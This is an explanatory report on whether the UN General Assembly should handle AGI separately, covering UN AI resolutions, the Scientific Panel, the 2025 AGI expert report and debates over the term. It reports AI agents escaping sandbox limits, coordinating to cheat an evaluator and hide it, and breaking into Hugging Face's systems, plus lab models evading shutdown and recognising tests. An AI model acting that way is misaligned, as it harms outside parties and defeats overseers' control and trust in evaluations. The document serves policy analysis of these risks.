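# Should the UN General Assembly treat AGI and superintelligence as a separate issue?

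## What has the UN done about AI, and where does AGI appear in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of either, and some think AGI already exists. The term "frontier AI" is easier to apply because it covers the most capable models at a given time, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

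In May 2025 a group of experts working for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) asked the Assembly to treat AGI as a separate issue. The council is made up of former Assembly presidents and advises the UN, but is not a UN organ. The experts wanted a special session on AGI, held outside the regular yearly session, that would consider a treaty and an agency. The Assembly's work covers AI in general. Whether it should treat AGI separately depends on whether the risks are real, whether "AGI" is the right category for them, and whether the Assembly is the right place to deal with them. A government could easily believe the risks are real but reject both the category and the venue.

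### What the General Assembly can do

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss almost any international question and recommend action, but its resolutions do not bind states. The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. The Security Council can issue binding orders on peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

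Besides making recommendations, the Assembly can create bodies and start treaty talks. In 1990 it set up the committee that negotiated the UN climate convention, and in December 2024 it adopted a convention against cybercrime that one of its committees had drafted. Treaties like these bind only the states that ratify them. So the Assembly could open talks on AGI over the objections of the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but it could not make either country join the resulting treaty. The Charter also requires the Secretary-General to call a special session if a majority of members asks for one, so 97 states could force a debate, but they could not force an outcome.

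### The texts of 2024

The official track on AI starts with UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The first two paragraphs are about development. In them, the members resolved to bridge "digital divides", the gaps in access to technology between and within countries, and to use AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Their list of dangers includes wider divides, bias, discrimination, damage to reliable information, invasions of privacy, accidents and malicious use, but not AGI or loss of control. The closest they came to either was a brief mention of "advanced" AI systems in a clause about sharing information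 on risks. The members left regulation to national governments and did not propose an agency.

During the debate, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her example was deepfakes that undercut political debate, but AGI researchers usually mean something quite different by "existential".

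China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries get infrastructure, skills, financing and technology. It covers risk in little more than half a sentence of the preamble, on improper or malicious design and use, and does not mention AGI, loss of control or a new agency. Both resolutions exclude military AI. Both also offered something to the large majority of UN members that build no frontier models and worry about being left behind, which probably helps explain why two rival powers each found so many co-sponsors.

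A more ambitious document, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. It was the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres had formed the previous October. The report starts with the fair distribution of AI's benefits, then covers bias, surveillance, false outputs from language models, disinformation, threats to peace and security, and energy use. It also stresses that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It observes that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve. This is a statement about present ignorance, which is weaker than a warning that people might lose control of an autonomous system.

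The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency, but it said states might need to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Both conditions are matters of degree, so governments can disagree about whether the risks already meet them. Much of the later case for an AGI agency is the claim that they do or soon will.

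World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. Its five objectives begin with closing digital divides and end with AI governance. The leaders committed to identifying and mitigating risks and ensuring human oversight of technology, but they did not single out AGI or loss of control, and they created no agency. They took up two of the Advisory Body's ideas, the scientific panel and the dialogue, and again addressed only the non-military domain.

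### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution turned the two ideas into institutions by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

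The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly later appointed the members, with the US voting against. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, and can add shorter "thematic briefs" as they see fit. The Assembly required the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could not recommend an AGI treaty even if all 40 members believed the world needed one.

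The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Assembly created it to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides, and listed seven topics for it. The first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the sixth includes "robust human oversight". A delegate could raise AGI under the first topic, but the resolution does not mention AGI, loss of control or a new agency.

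Money is short as well. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited donors to add voluntary contributions.

As in its earlier texts, the Assembly kept both bodies out of military AI. This matters little for most of the topics on the list, but it matters a lot for AGI. Neither body can address a good part of the worry about AGI, which is that states will race to build it for strategic advantage or hand weapons to systems they cannot reliably stop.

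The Dialogue formally launched on 25 September 2025, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Its first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That review is the next scheduled opportunity to put AGI on the official agenda. The Assembly may also use it to decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

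### How the Scientific Panel came to loss of control

In the spring of 2026, the Scientific Panel seemed likely to say little about AGI, though the evidence is second-hand. It comes from *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), slides prepared that May for the Council of Presidents by Jerome Glenn, a futurist who chaired the expert group behind the 2025 AGI report. In them, Glenn attributes a remark to Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. By this account, the Panel had no working group on AGI, though one group was looking at misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) and related security and safety issues. Most members worried more about current harms, inequality, concentrated power, human rights, the environment and the global South. Academics as well as members with ties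 to industry resisted anything more hypothetical. Bengio reportedly expected the coming report to mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

Glenn had a stake in the matter, since another of his slides proposed that the Panel set up an AGI working group. But he was also in a position to know, because Bengio had been a member of his expert group, and the remark is specific enough that it probably reflects a real exchange.

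The prediction about the report was wrong. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put loss of control in the executive summary and returned to it in three later sections. "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking," the panel wrote, adding that the gap between capabilities and methods of managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It based this partly on laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and partly on signs that leading models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which would make reassuring test results less reliable.

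Loss of control is also the first item in the Panel's discussion of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. The members described two ways the danger could grow. The first is that people give agents more freedom to act while the available oversight cannot reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The second is a feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The Panel judged that faster progress makes loss of control more likely, because it is harder to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". This phrase is close to a description of superintelligence. The members also listed "self-improving agents" among the long-term directions of the field.

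Yet AGI and superintelligence appear only once in the main text, in a passage on how the meaning of "AI" has shifted from symbolic AI to machine learning, then to generative and agentic AI, "and sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". The Panel defined neither term, and it used measurements to describe how capable AI had become. Top scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

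The Panel's report treated loss of control as one serious risk among many and gave far more space to other subjects, including languages, labour markets, health, schools, elections and child safety. As examples of future thematic briefs, the Panel named topics such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Glenn's description of the members' priorities was therefore more accurate than the prediction that came with it.

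The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then changed their order of work because of an incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's yearly debate.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks inside sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them. The agents got around the network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026)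 cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents worked together on a message board to cheat on their task and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to notice, including in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue and had later concluded that its models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The company called the incident the most severe of its kind it had found, and traced it mainly to a highly capable research model used only internally.

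The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut off an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal is not the one they intended, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it. He said all three had come together in a real system outside the laboratory.

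The Panel concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better sandboxes may not be enough, since a more capable agent could understand a safeguard and plan around it. The members also noted that such failures can cross national borders, and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. They suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of "collective security" and not only of how companies govern themselves. That phrase is sensitive at the UN because collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, and the Assembly had excluded military matters from the Panel's remit.

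The incident is better evidence than the shutdown experiments in one respect, because the agents harmed an outside company that had no part in the test. It was still far from a catastrophe, and people did stop the agents, though the Panel said this is little evidence about more capable ones. The Panel gave no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. It reviewed practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations. An Associated Press report, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), described the brief as a warning of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm, but "slight" should not be read as the Panel's estimate of the probability.

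Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel emphasised the wrong lesson, because the incident was above all a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, the Panel turned a company's misconduct into a technical mystery and sidelined legal liability, a tool that already works. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had herself advised the UN on AI as a member of its Advisory Body. The critics have a point about emphasis, although the Panel did blame poor security. The two explanations are also fairly compatible. OpenAI's lapses created what Bengio calls the permissive environment, and liability would give companies a reason to fix them. Liability would do less about the misaligned goals unless developers knew how to train them away, and the Panel found in July that reliable methods for retaining control do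 not yet exist.

In Glenn's summary of the 2025 AGI report, the first catastrophic risk is that AI becomes uncontrollable and that reliable human oversight might be impossible to restore. Sixteen months after the report, the UN's own scientists devoted their first brief to nearly the same risk, based on agents that already existed. Their definition of loss of control does not depend on whether a system matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would cover a narrow hacking agent that nobody can stop but not an AGI that reliably obeys a shutdown order.

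## What did the 2025 report ask the General Assembly to do, and why?

The 2025 AGI report asked for a special session of the General Assembly, where member states would consider an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

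### How the request came about

The idea of a special session is older than the panel that recommended it. Glenn runs the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. In its *Open letter to the President of UNGA for Governance of the Transition* (September 2024), 230 people from politics, business and universities asked the Assembly's incoming president, Philémon Yang, to call a special session on AGI. They also wanted a UN convention on AI, with one part on AGI and another on narrow AI, meaning systems with limited purposes.

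About seven weeks later the Council of Presidents invited Glenn to speak in Seoul. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* (2024) that the former presidents issued a Seoul Declaration calling for a group to write a statement on AGI, which would lead to a special session. They asked him to help shape the statement.

*Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch edition of the UNCPGA report, ends with the panel's terms of reference, which required the panel to concentrate on AGI that nobody had yet built. The council reasoned that UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and the Assembly had already done a lot of work on narrower AI, and that AGI lacked similar attention. It also wrote that a special session was probably the quickest and cheapest way to start a global conversation. So the panel's main recommendation was already in its instructions. The recommendation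 may still be right, but the nine experts' agreement would be better evidence for it if they had started from an open question.

Besides Glenn, the panel's members were:

- Yoshua Bengio and another prominent computer scientist, Stuart Russell
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk
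- José Jaime Villalobos, an international lawyer at the same institute
- Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute
- Mariana Todorova, a former Bulgarian member of parliament who chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch

The group was technically strong, and Xue's presence matters because an AGI treaty would achieve little without China. But most members already worked on the risks of advanced AI, and none was a prominent AGI sceptic.

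The council had only passed the report on to the Assembly's serving president, and member states had not voted on it, but some news outlets treated it as a statement by the UN. NDTV reported in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* that the United Nations had warned about AGI, and Oneindia reported much the same in *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action*.

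### The argument for an Assembly session

The panel's case comes down to five premises:

1. AGI may well arrive this decade.
2. AGI could cause catastrophic harm without any human misusing it.
3. Competition between companies and between states weakens safety.
4. International institutions take years to build, so work on them has to start now.
5. The risk is global and only the UN includes every country, so the UN should lead, starting with the General Assembly.

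In a set of slides, the Millennium Project (2025) listed the panel's reasons for thinking that AGI might well come within the decade. They included "scaling laws", the regular way in which models improve with more computing power and data, and research spending of about ten times the Manhattan Project's. The spending shows that companies are trying to build AGI, but not that they will succeed. The fall in experts' estimates of how long AGI will take is better evidence, and Russell is a good example. In the Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), he expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI. Two years later he put his name to the report that said AGI might well come within the decade. That premise has held up well so far, and by May 2026 Glenn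 was telling the council that some people thought AGI, as the report defined it, had already arrived.

The premise about autonomous harm has also gained support. The panel wrote that today's risks come mainly from human misuse, whereas AGI could form and carry out catastrophic plans by itself. Its evidence in 2025 was mostly laboratory tests in which models schemed or recognised that they were being tested. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are much better evidence, but they also undermine the contrast between AGI and today's AI. If existing agents can already do serious harm that nobody intended, governments have no reason to wait for AGI, and less reason to give it a separate track.

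The panel feared six outcomes: irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, existential catastrophe, and the loss of AGI's benefits. Not all of them depend on autonomy, since people could cause several by misusing or monopolising systems that fall short of AGI.

The claim about competition is plausible, and the warnings that OpenAI missed are consistent with it. But competition also makes the panel's remedy harder to achieve, because the more intense the race, the less willing the front-runners will be to sign anything that slows them down. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped popularise the term "AGI", told the Millennium Project in 2023 that states would sign such treaties and then not obey them.

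Institutions take years to build. States adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992, about a year and a half after the Assembly started the talks, and it took effect in March 1994, which is fast for a treaty. But binding limits on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in effect from 2005. If AGI is about five years away, a framework convention on this schedule would arrive in time, but its detailed duties would come too late. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn hoped to get everything done in three years, including creating an agency.

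The weakest step in the argument is from the risk being global to the General Assembly being the right body to address it. A few actors can create a risk that affects the whole world. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. A deal between the United States and China would cover most of them. An anonymous retired OECD official whom the Millennium Project consulted in 2023 suggested roughly this order: start with the United States, add China, then add other countries as they develop advanced AI, and aim for a universal agreement in the long run.

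The panel argued that all nations need representation, and that only the UN currently seems well placed to provide it. This is a good argument about legitimacy, because Kenya and Peru would suffer from an uncontrollable AI as much as anyone but would have no say in a deal between the United States and China. It is a weaker argument about control, because adding 191 countries to the talks doesn't make the two that matter most more likely to agree. The Assembly is also not the UN's only forum for AI. The Security Council held sessions on it in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as Glenn noted, though the United States and China each have a veto there.

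In its conclusion, the panel made the more modest claim that the Assembly is the right place to start a global discussion. The five premises support that claim, but they don't show that the Assembly should run treaty talks or that the discussion has to be about AGI alone.

### The four proposals

The observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings. The experts wanted it to draw on the UN's Scientific Panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. The UN could also build on the OECD's plans to measure progress towards AGI. The hard part would be getting information from companies. An observatory could have warned governments about OpenAI's agents sooner than the Scientific Panel did only if OpenAI had told it what was happening. The experts did not say whether companies would have to report to the observatory.

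The report doesn't explain its certification proposal. Under that heading, the panel repeated a general paragraph from earlier in the report about AGI perhaps coming this decade and the need for robust governance. This looks like an editing mistake. It appears in both the Dutch edition and the English extracts in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post by the futurist David Wood. Slides that Glenn made later that year describe the proposal more fully, as a certification system that would identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI. Certifiers would verify that an AGI system is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive, and that its developer works securely.

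Inspectors could check a developer's security today, using methods from other industries. Checking a model for deception is much harder if the model can detect that it is being tested. If governments relied on a certificate based on a model's good behaviour under observation, that might be worse than having no certificate.

The framework convention is the most developed of the four. It would set shared objectives and sort AGI into tiers of risk. International action would get stronger with each tier, from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest work. The convention would also include red lines (behaviours or uses that governments agree to prohibit) or "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response). States could join while they still disagree about details, and add protocols as the technology changes. The tiers only work if someone can measure which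 tier a system belongs in. The panel cited a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for this design. The proposal's title refers to "global AI challenges", not AGI, so the same structure could presumably work without a separate AGI category.

The last proposal is for a study, ideally a fast one, of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. This is a smaller request than many accounts of the report suggest. The UNCPGA panel was not entirely consistent, since its conclusion lists a dedicated agency among the things that would make a good outcome more likely.

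### Would an AGI agency resemble the IAEA?

The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible model, but warned that AGI is far more complex than nuclear energy. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil facilities, such as power plants and research reactors, to ensure that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to military programmes. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes these inspections as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

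Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, seal and count. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive computing sites that are hard to hide, and very few companies can make the equipment. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 worldwide. AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear technology in this respect.

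By counting chips, inspectors could learn who is able to train a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, told the Millennium Project that AI also lacks a dividing line like the fairly clear one between nuclear energy and bombs. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Stewart also doubted that the nuclear model suits AI. Even Glenn once had doubts. An appendix to the 2023 study, drawn from one of his papers, describes a body like the IAEA as "likely to be too static to manage AGI".

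An AGI agency would also differ politically from the IAEA, which mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't acquire them and has never had the job of disarming the countries that already had them. An AGI agency would have to inspect the leaders first, above all the United States and China. Countries under nuclear inspection also got help with civil nuclear technology in return. The panel hoped that sharing AGI's benefits would play a similar role, but that gives little to the countries doing the sharing. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who has proposed an international AI agency, doubts that states want such a body. If he is right, a feasibility study could solve every technical problem and still have no effect.

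### The study behind the proposals

Before the panel existed, the Millennium Project had spent two years collecting views on how to govern AGI. Its steering committee wrote 22 questions and chose 55 "experts and thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this stage. The Millennium Project (2025) named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the 55 in its publicity for Glenn's 2025 book on the results. The researchers interviewed only some of the group, and others sent written answers. For the rest, the researchers used public statements, such as Altman's on YouTube and OpenAI's blog.

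Many of the 55 wanted some kind of international body. Russell thought something like the IAEA "would be a start", and Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at a UN crime research institute, argued that any workable agreement has to begin at the UN and include every major AGI country. But Goertzel thought real global control would take a police state. The retired OECD official also thought it would take extreme measures but was prepared to accept them, including invading a country about to endanger everyone.

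The researchers next invited a wider group to rate about 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance in an online survey. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their answers until the end of 2023. For the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in to the survey. Of these, 229 gave at least one answer, according to *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), a review by Wood, who had conducted some of the earlier interviews.

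The most popular rule was that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch, which 75% of respondents rated 9 or 10 out of 10. Another 57% gave those scores to compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI, and 49% to a clear distinction between governing AGI and governing narrow AI. The governance models did less well:

| Model | Rated its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
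| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% |

Each model had between 179 and 190 ratings, so gaps of a few points would mean little even in a random sample. This sample wasn't random, because the Millennium Project recruited people largely through its own network. Of those who took part, 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and they were presumably more interested in AGI than most. The survey is useful as a collection of ideas and objections, but not as an estimate of how many experts, let alone governments, support an AGI agency.

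Several participants thought that, with a two-division agency, officials would struggle to tell AGI from other AI and would argue over who was responsible for what. The researchers had put frontier models in the narrow division, which did not deal with AGI, so that division would probably have been responsible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Who can call a special session

Since the report came out, its supporters have mostly lobbied UN officials. In September 2025, members of the Council of Presidents had dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that they discussed AGI and that arrangements were under way to brief member states on the report's recommendations.

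The Club of Rome, a network best known for its 1972 report on the limits to economic growth, joined the call the following March. In its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, Glenn and others argued that the Scientific Panel would need a full year to produce its first results, and that AI would advance by several generations in that time. But the Panel published a preliminary report four months later. The letter went to Baerbock and also to the Secretary-General, his technology envoy and the Panel's two co-chairs. The organisers' press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (Club of Rome, 2026), described it as calling on these officials to convene a special session.

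None of them could do so alone. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the request must come from a majority of member states or from the Security Council. The Assembly's rules let a single country start the process. The Secretary-General then asks the other members whether they agree, and the session goes ahead if a majority agrees within 30 days. The Assembly can also set a date itself by passing a resolution. The letter's signatories seem to have understood this, since they asked Baerbock's office to circulate the report and organise a briefing "leading to" a session. They most needed a government willing to sponsor the idea.

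They apparently had no request from member states by May 2026, when Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents and still listed one as a next step. His list also included more letters, a draft treaty on "AI and AGI" by the Future of Life Institute, and a resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" that would study a "UN AI/AGI Agency". Both titles were broader than the report's, which may have been a concession to governments that did not want AGI handled separately.

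A special session can achieve a good deal when states want it to. In June 2001 the Assembly held one on HIV/AIDS, when about 36 million people were living with the virus. Members adopted a declaration that set targets with deadlines, such as cutting infection among young people in the worst-affected countries by a quarter by 2005. They also called for annual spending of $7–10 billion in poorer countries and backed a new global health fund, which began work in January 2002. The declaration was not binding, and its drafters left out explicit mention of gay men and other high-risk groups to get consensus. But no country gained an advantage from spreading HIV, and governments largely knew which measures would help. With AGI, the leading countries hope to gain a great deal from developing it first, and nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

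## Is AGI too vague or speculative a subject for the UN?

Some scholars doubt that a government sponsoring a special session on AGI could explain to the other members what the session was about, because the term has no settled meaning. Others think forecasts of AGI are unreliable and mostly help the companies that issue them. Many developing countries worry that the UN will spend its limited time on a hypothetical technology while they still lack computing power, money and trained people.

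### The trouble with the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that the term gives people the impression that they share a goal when they don't. In 2018, OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The AI researcher François Chollet would say AGI has been achieved only when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. A system could be profitable enough to meet the companies' definition without meeting Chollet's.

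This false consensus is one of six "traps" the paper describes. Another is bad science, since almost any result can count as progress towards a vague goal. Definitions of AGI also present value judgements, such as which abilities matter, as purely technical. Money or luck can make a goal popular even when there are no good reasons to pursue it. "General" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, and developers can use the word to put off deciding what a tool is for. Finally, the pursuit of AGI tends to exclude affected communities, other academic disciplines and anyone without a very large computing budget.

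The paper addresses researchers, and not all of its argument applies to diplomats. It notes that privacy and fairness are contested concepts too, and that disagreement about them can be healthy. A footnote adds that strong agreement on a single goal may be crucial for collective action on a problem like climate change, and an AGI treaty would be roughly that kind of collective action.

AGI could be defined more precisely. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might work, but they think the word has cultural associations that no definition will remove. Groups seeking more power and resources could therefore still use it to evoke a utopia or a catastrophe.

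Delegates can usefully debate AGI even if they define it differently. A treaty is harder, because states need to know when its duties apply. The General Assembly has had this problem with terrorism. Its members began negotiating a comprehensive convention in 2000, and more than two decades later they still disagreed about whom it should cover. But they did adopt treaties on terrorist bombings in 1997, terrorist financing in 1999 and nuclear terrorism in 2005, each of which describes particular acts.

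### Would the agents that attacked Hugging Face count as AGI?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 make a good test case, because investigators have documented much of what they did.

| Trigger for UN action | Did the agents meet it? | When would the UN have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 AGI report: equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | Disputed | Perhaps before July 2026, perhaps not for years |
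| Seoul Declaration: learns, edits its code and acts autonomously | Probably not | Once systems can rewrite themselves |
| Capability threshold: can break into a real organisation's network without human direction | Yes | When a test first shows the ability, or in July 2026 at the latest |

The wording in the first row comes from the Spanish edition of the 2025 AGI report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). We can't tell from the break-in whether the agents met that definition. It showed that they were good at hacking, planning and working together, but not whether the model behind them could match people at law or medicine, though it may well have been able to. The definition also doesn't specify how many tasks are enough, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A government that wanted action could therefore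 have said that the UN was already late, while one that didn't could have pointed to any task the model still failed.

The Seoul Declaration, which led to the expert panel, defines AGI more strictly. In the extract that dw2 reproduces, AGI can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously", and solves many new problems about as well as people or better. The agents acted autonomously, and they shared information on a message board, which is learning of a sort. But they apparently didn't edit their own code, so they probably wouldn't meet this definition.

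Waiting for a system that meets the Seoul Declaration's definition of AGI could be dangerous, even by the supporters' own account. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn divided AGI into three stages and put self-rewriting in the second, which he thought could come in two to five years. He warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn such a system off. If the UN waited that long, it would start work at about the point where Glenn thinks people may already have lost control. The panel's members could fairly answer that they wanted the UN to prepare before AGI arrived. That answer is enough for a debate or a feasibility study, but it doesn't help whoever has to draft the convention's duties.

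A capability threshold works better because people can test whether a model meets it. OpenAI could have tested for this ability before July, and any extra duties would have applied while the model was still inside the company. But thresholds can be badly chosen. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign for international prohibitions, and one of its examples is autonomous attacks on "hardened critical infrastructure targets", which probably wouldn't include Hugging Face. A threshold also needs reliable tests, as certification does.

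### Do the forecasts mainly serve AI companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will transform the world, but only about as fast as electricity or the internet did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and widespread adoption. Adoption depends on how fast organisations and laws change, so they expected it to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed, partly because they thought people would not give an AI system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important roles.

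The events of 2026 have weakened this last argument. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems without permission. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only internally, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy gave no protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice has held up better. They favoured strong cyber defences, monitoring and other forms of resilience over trying to stop AI from spreading, which they thought would concentrate power in a few companies. The Scientific Panel's finding that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity fits this advice, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Their distinction between what AI can do and how widely people use it also still looks right. According to a UN transcript of the briefing on the Panel's July report, Bengio said adoption and benefits were growing unevenly across countries and sectors.

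The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more suspicious of the term itself. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* treats AGI as a mythology that companies use to shut down other arguments. According to the report, companies claim that AGI will soon cure diseases or decide a race with China, and so investors should keep funding them, governments should help them get land and electricity, and regulators should leave them alone.

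The idea that AGI is mostly a sales story has become harder to defend. At the same briefing, Ressa noted that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But AI Now's argument about power doesn't depend on AI being weak, and if anything it gets stronger as AI improves. Ressa also noted that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. The "race" is now official rhetoric, too. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

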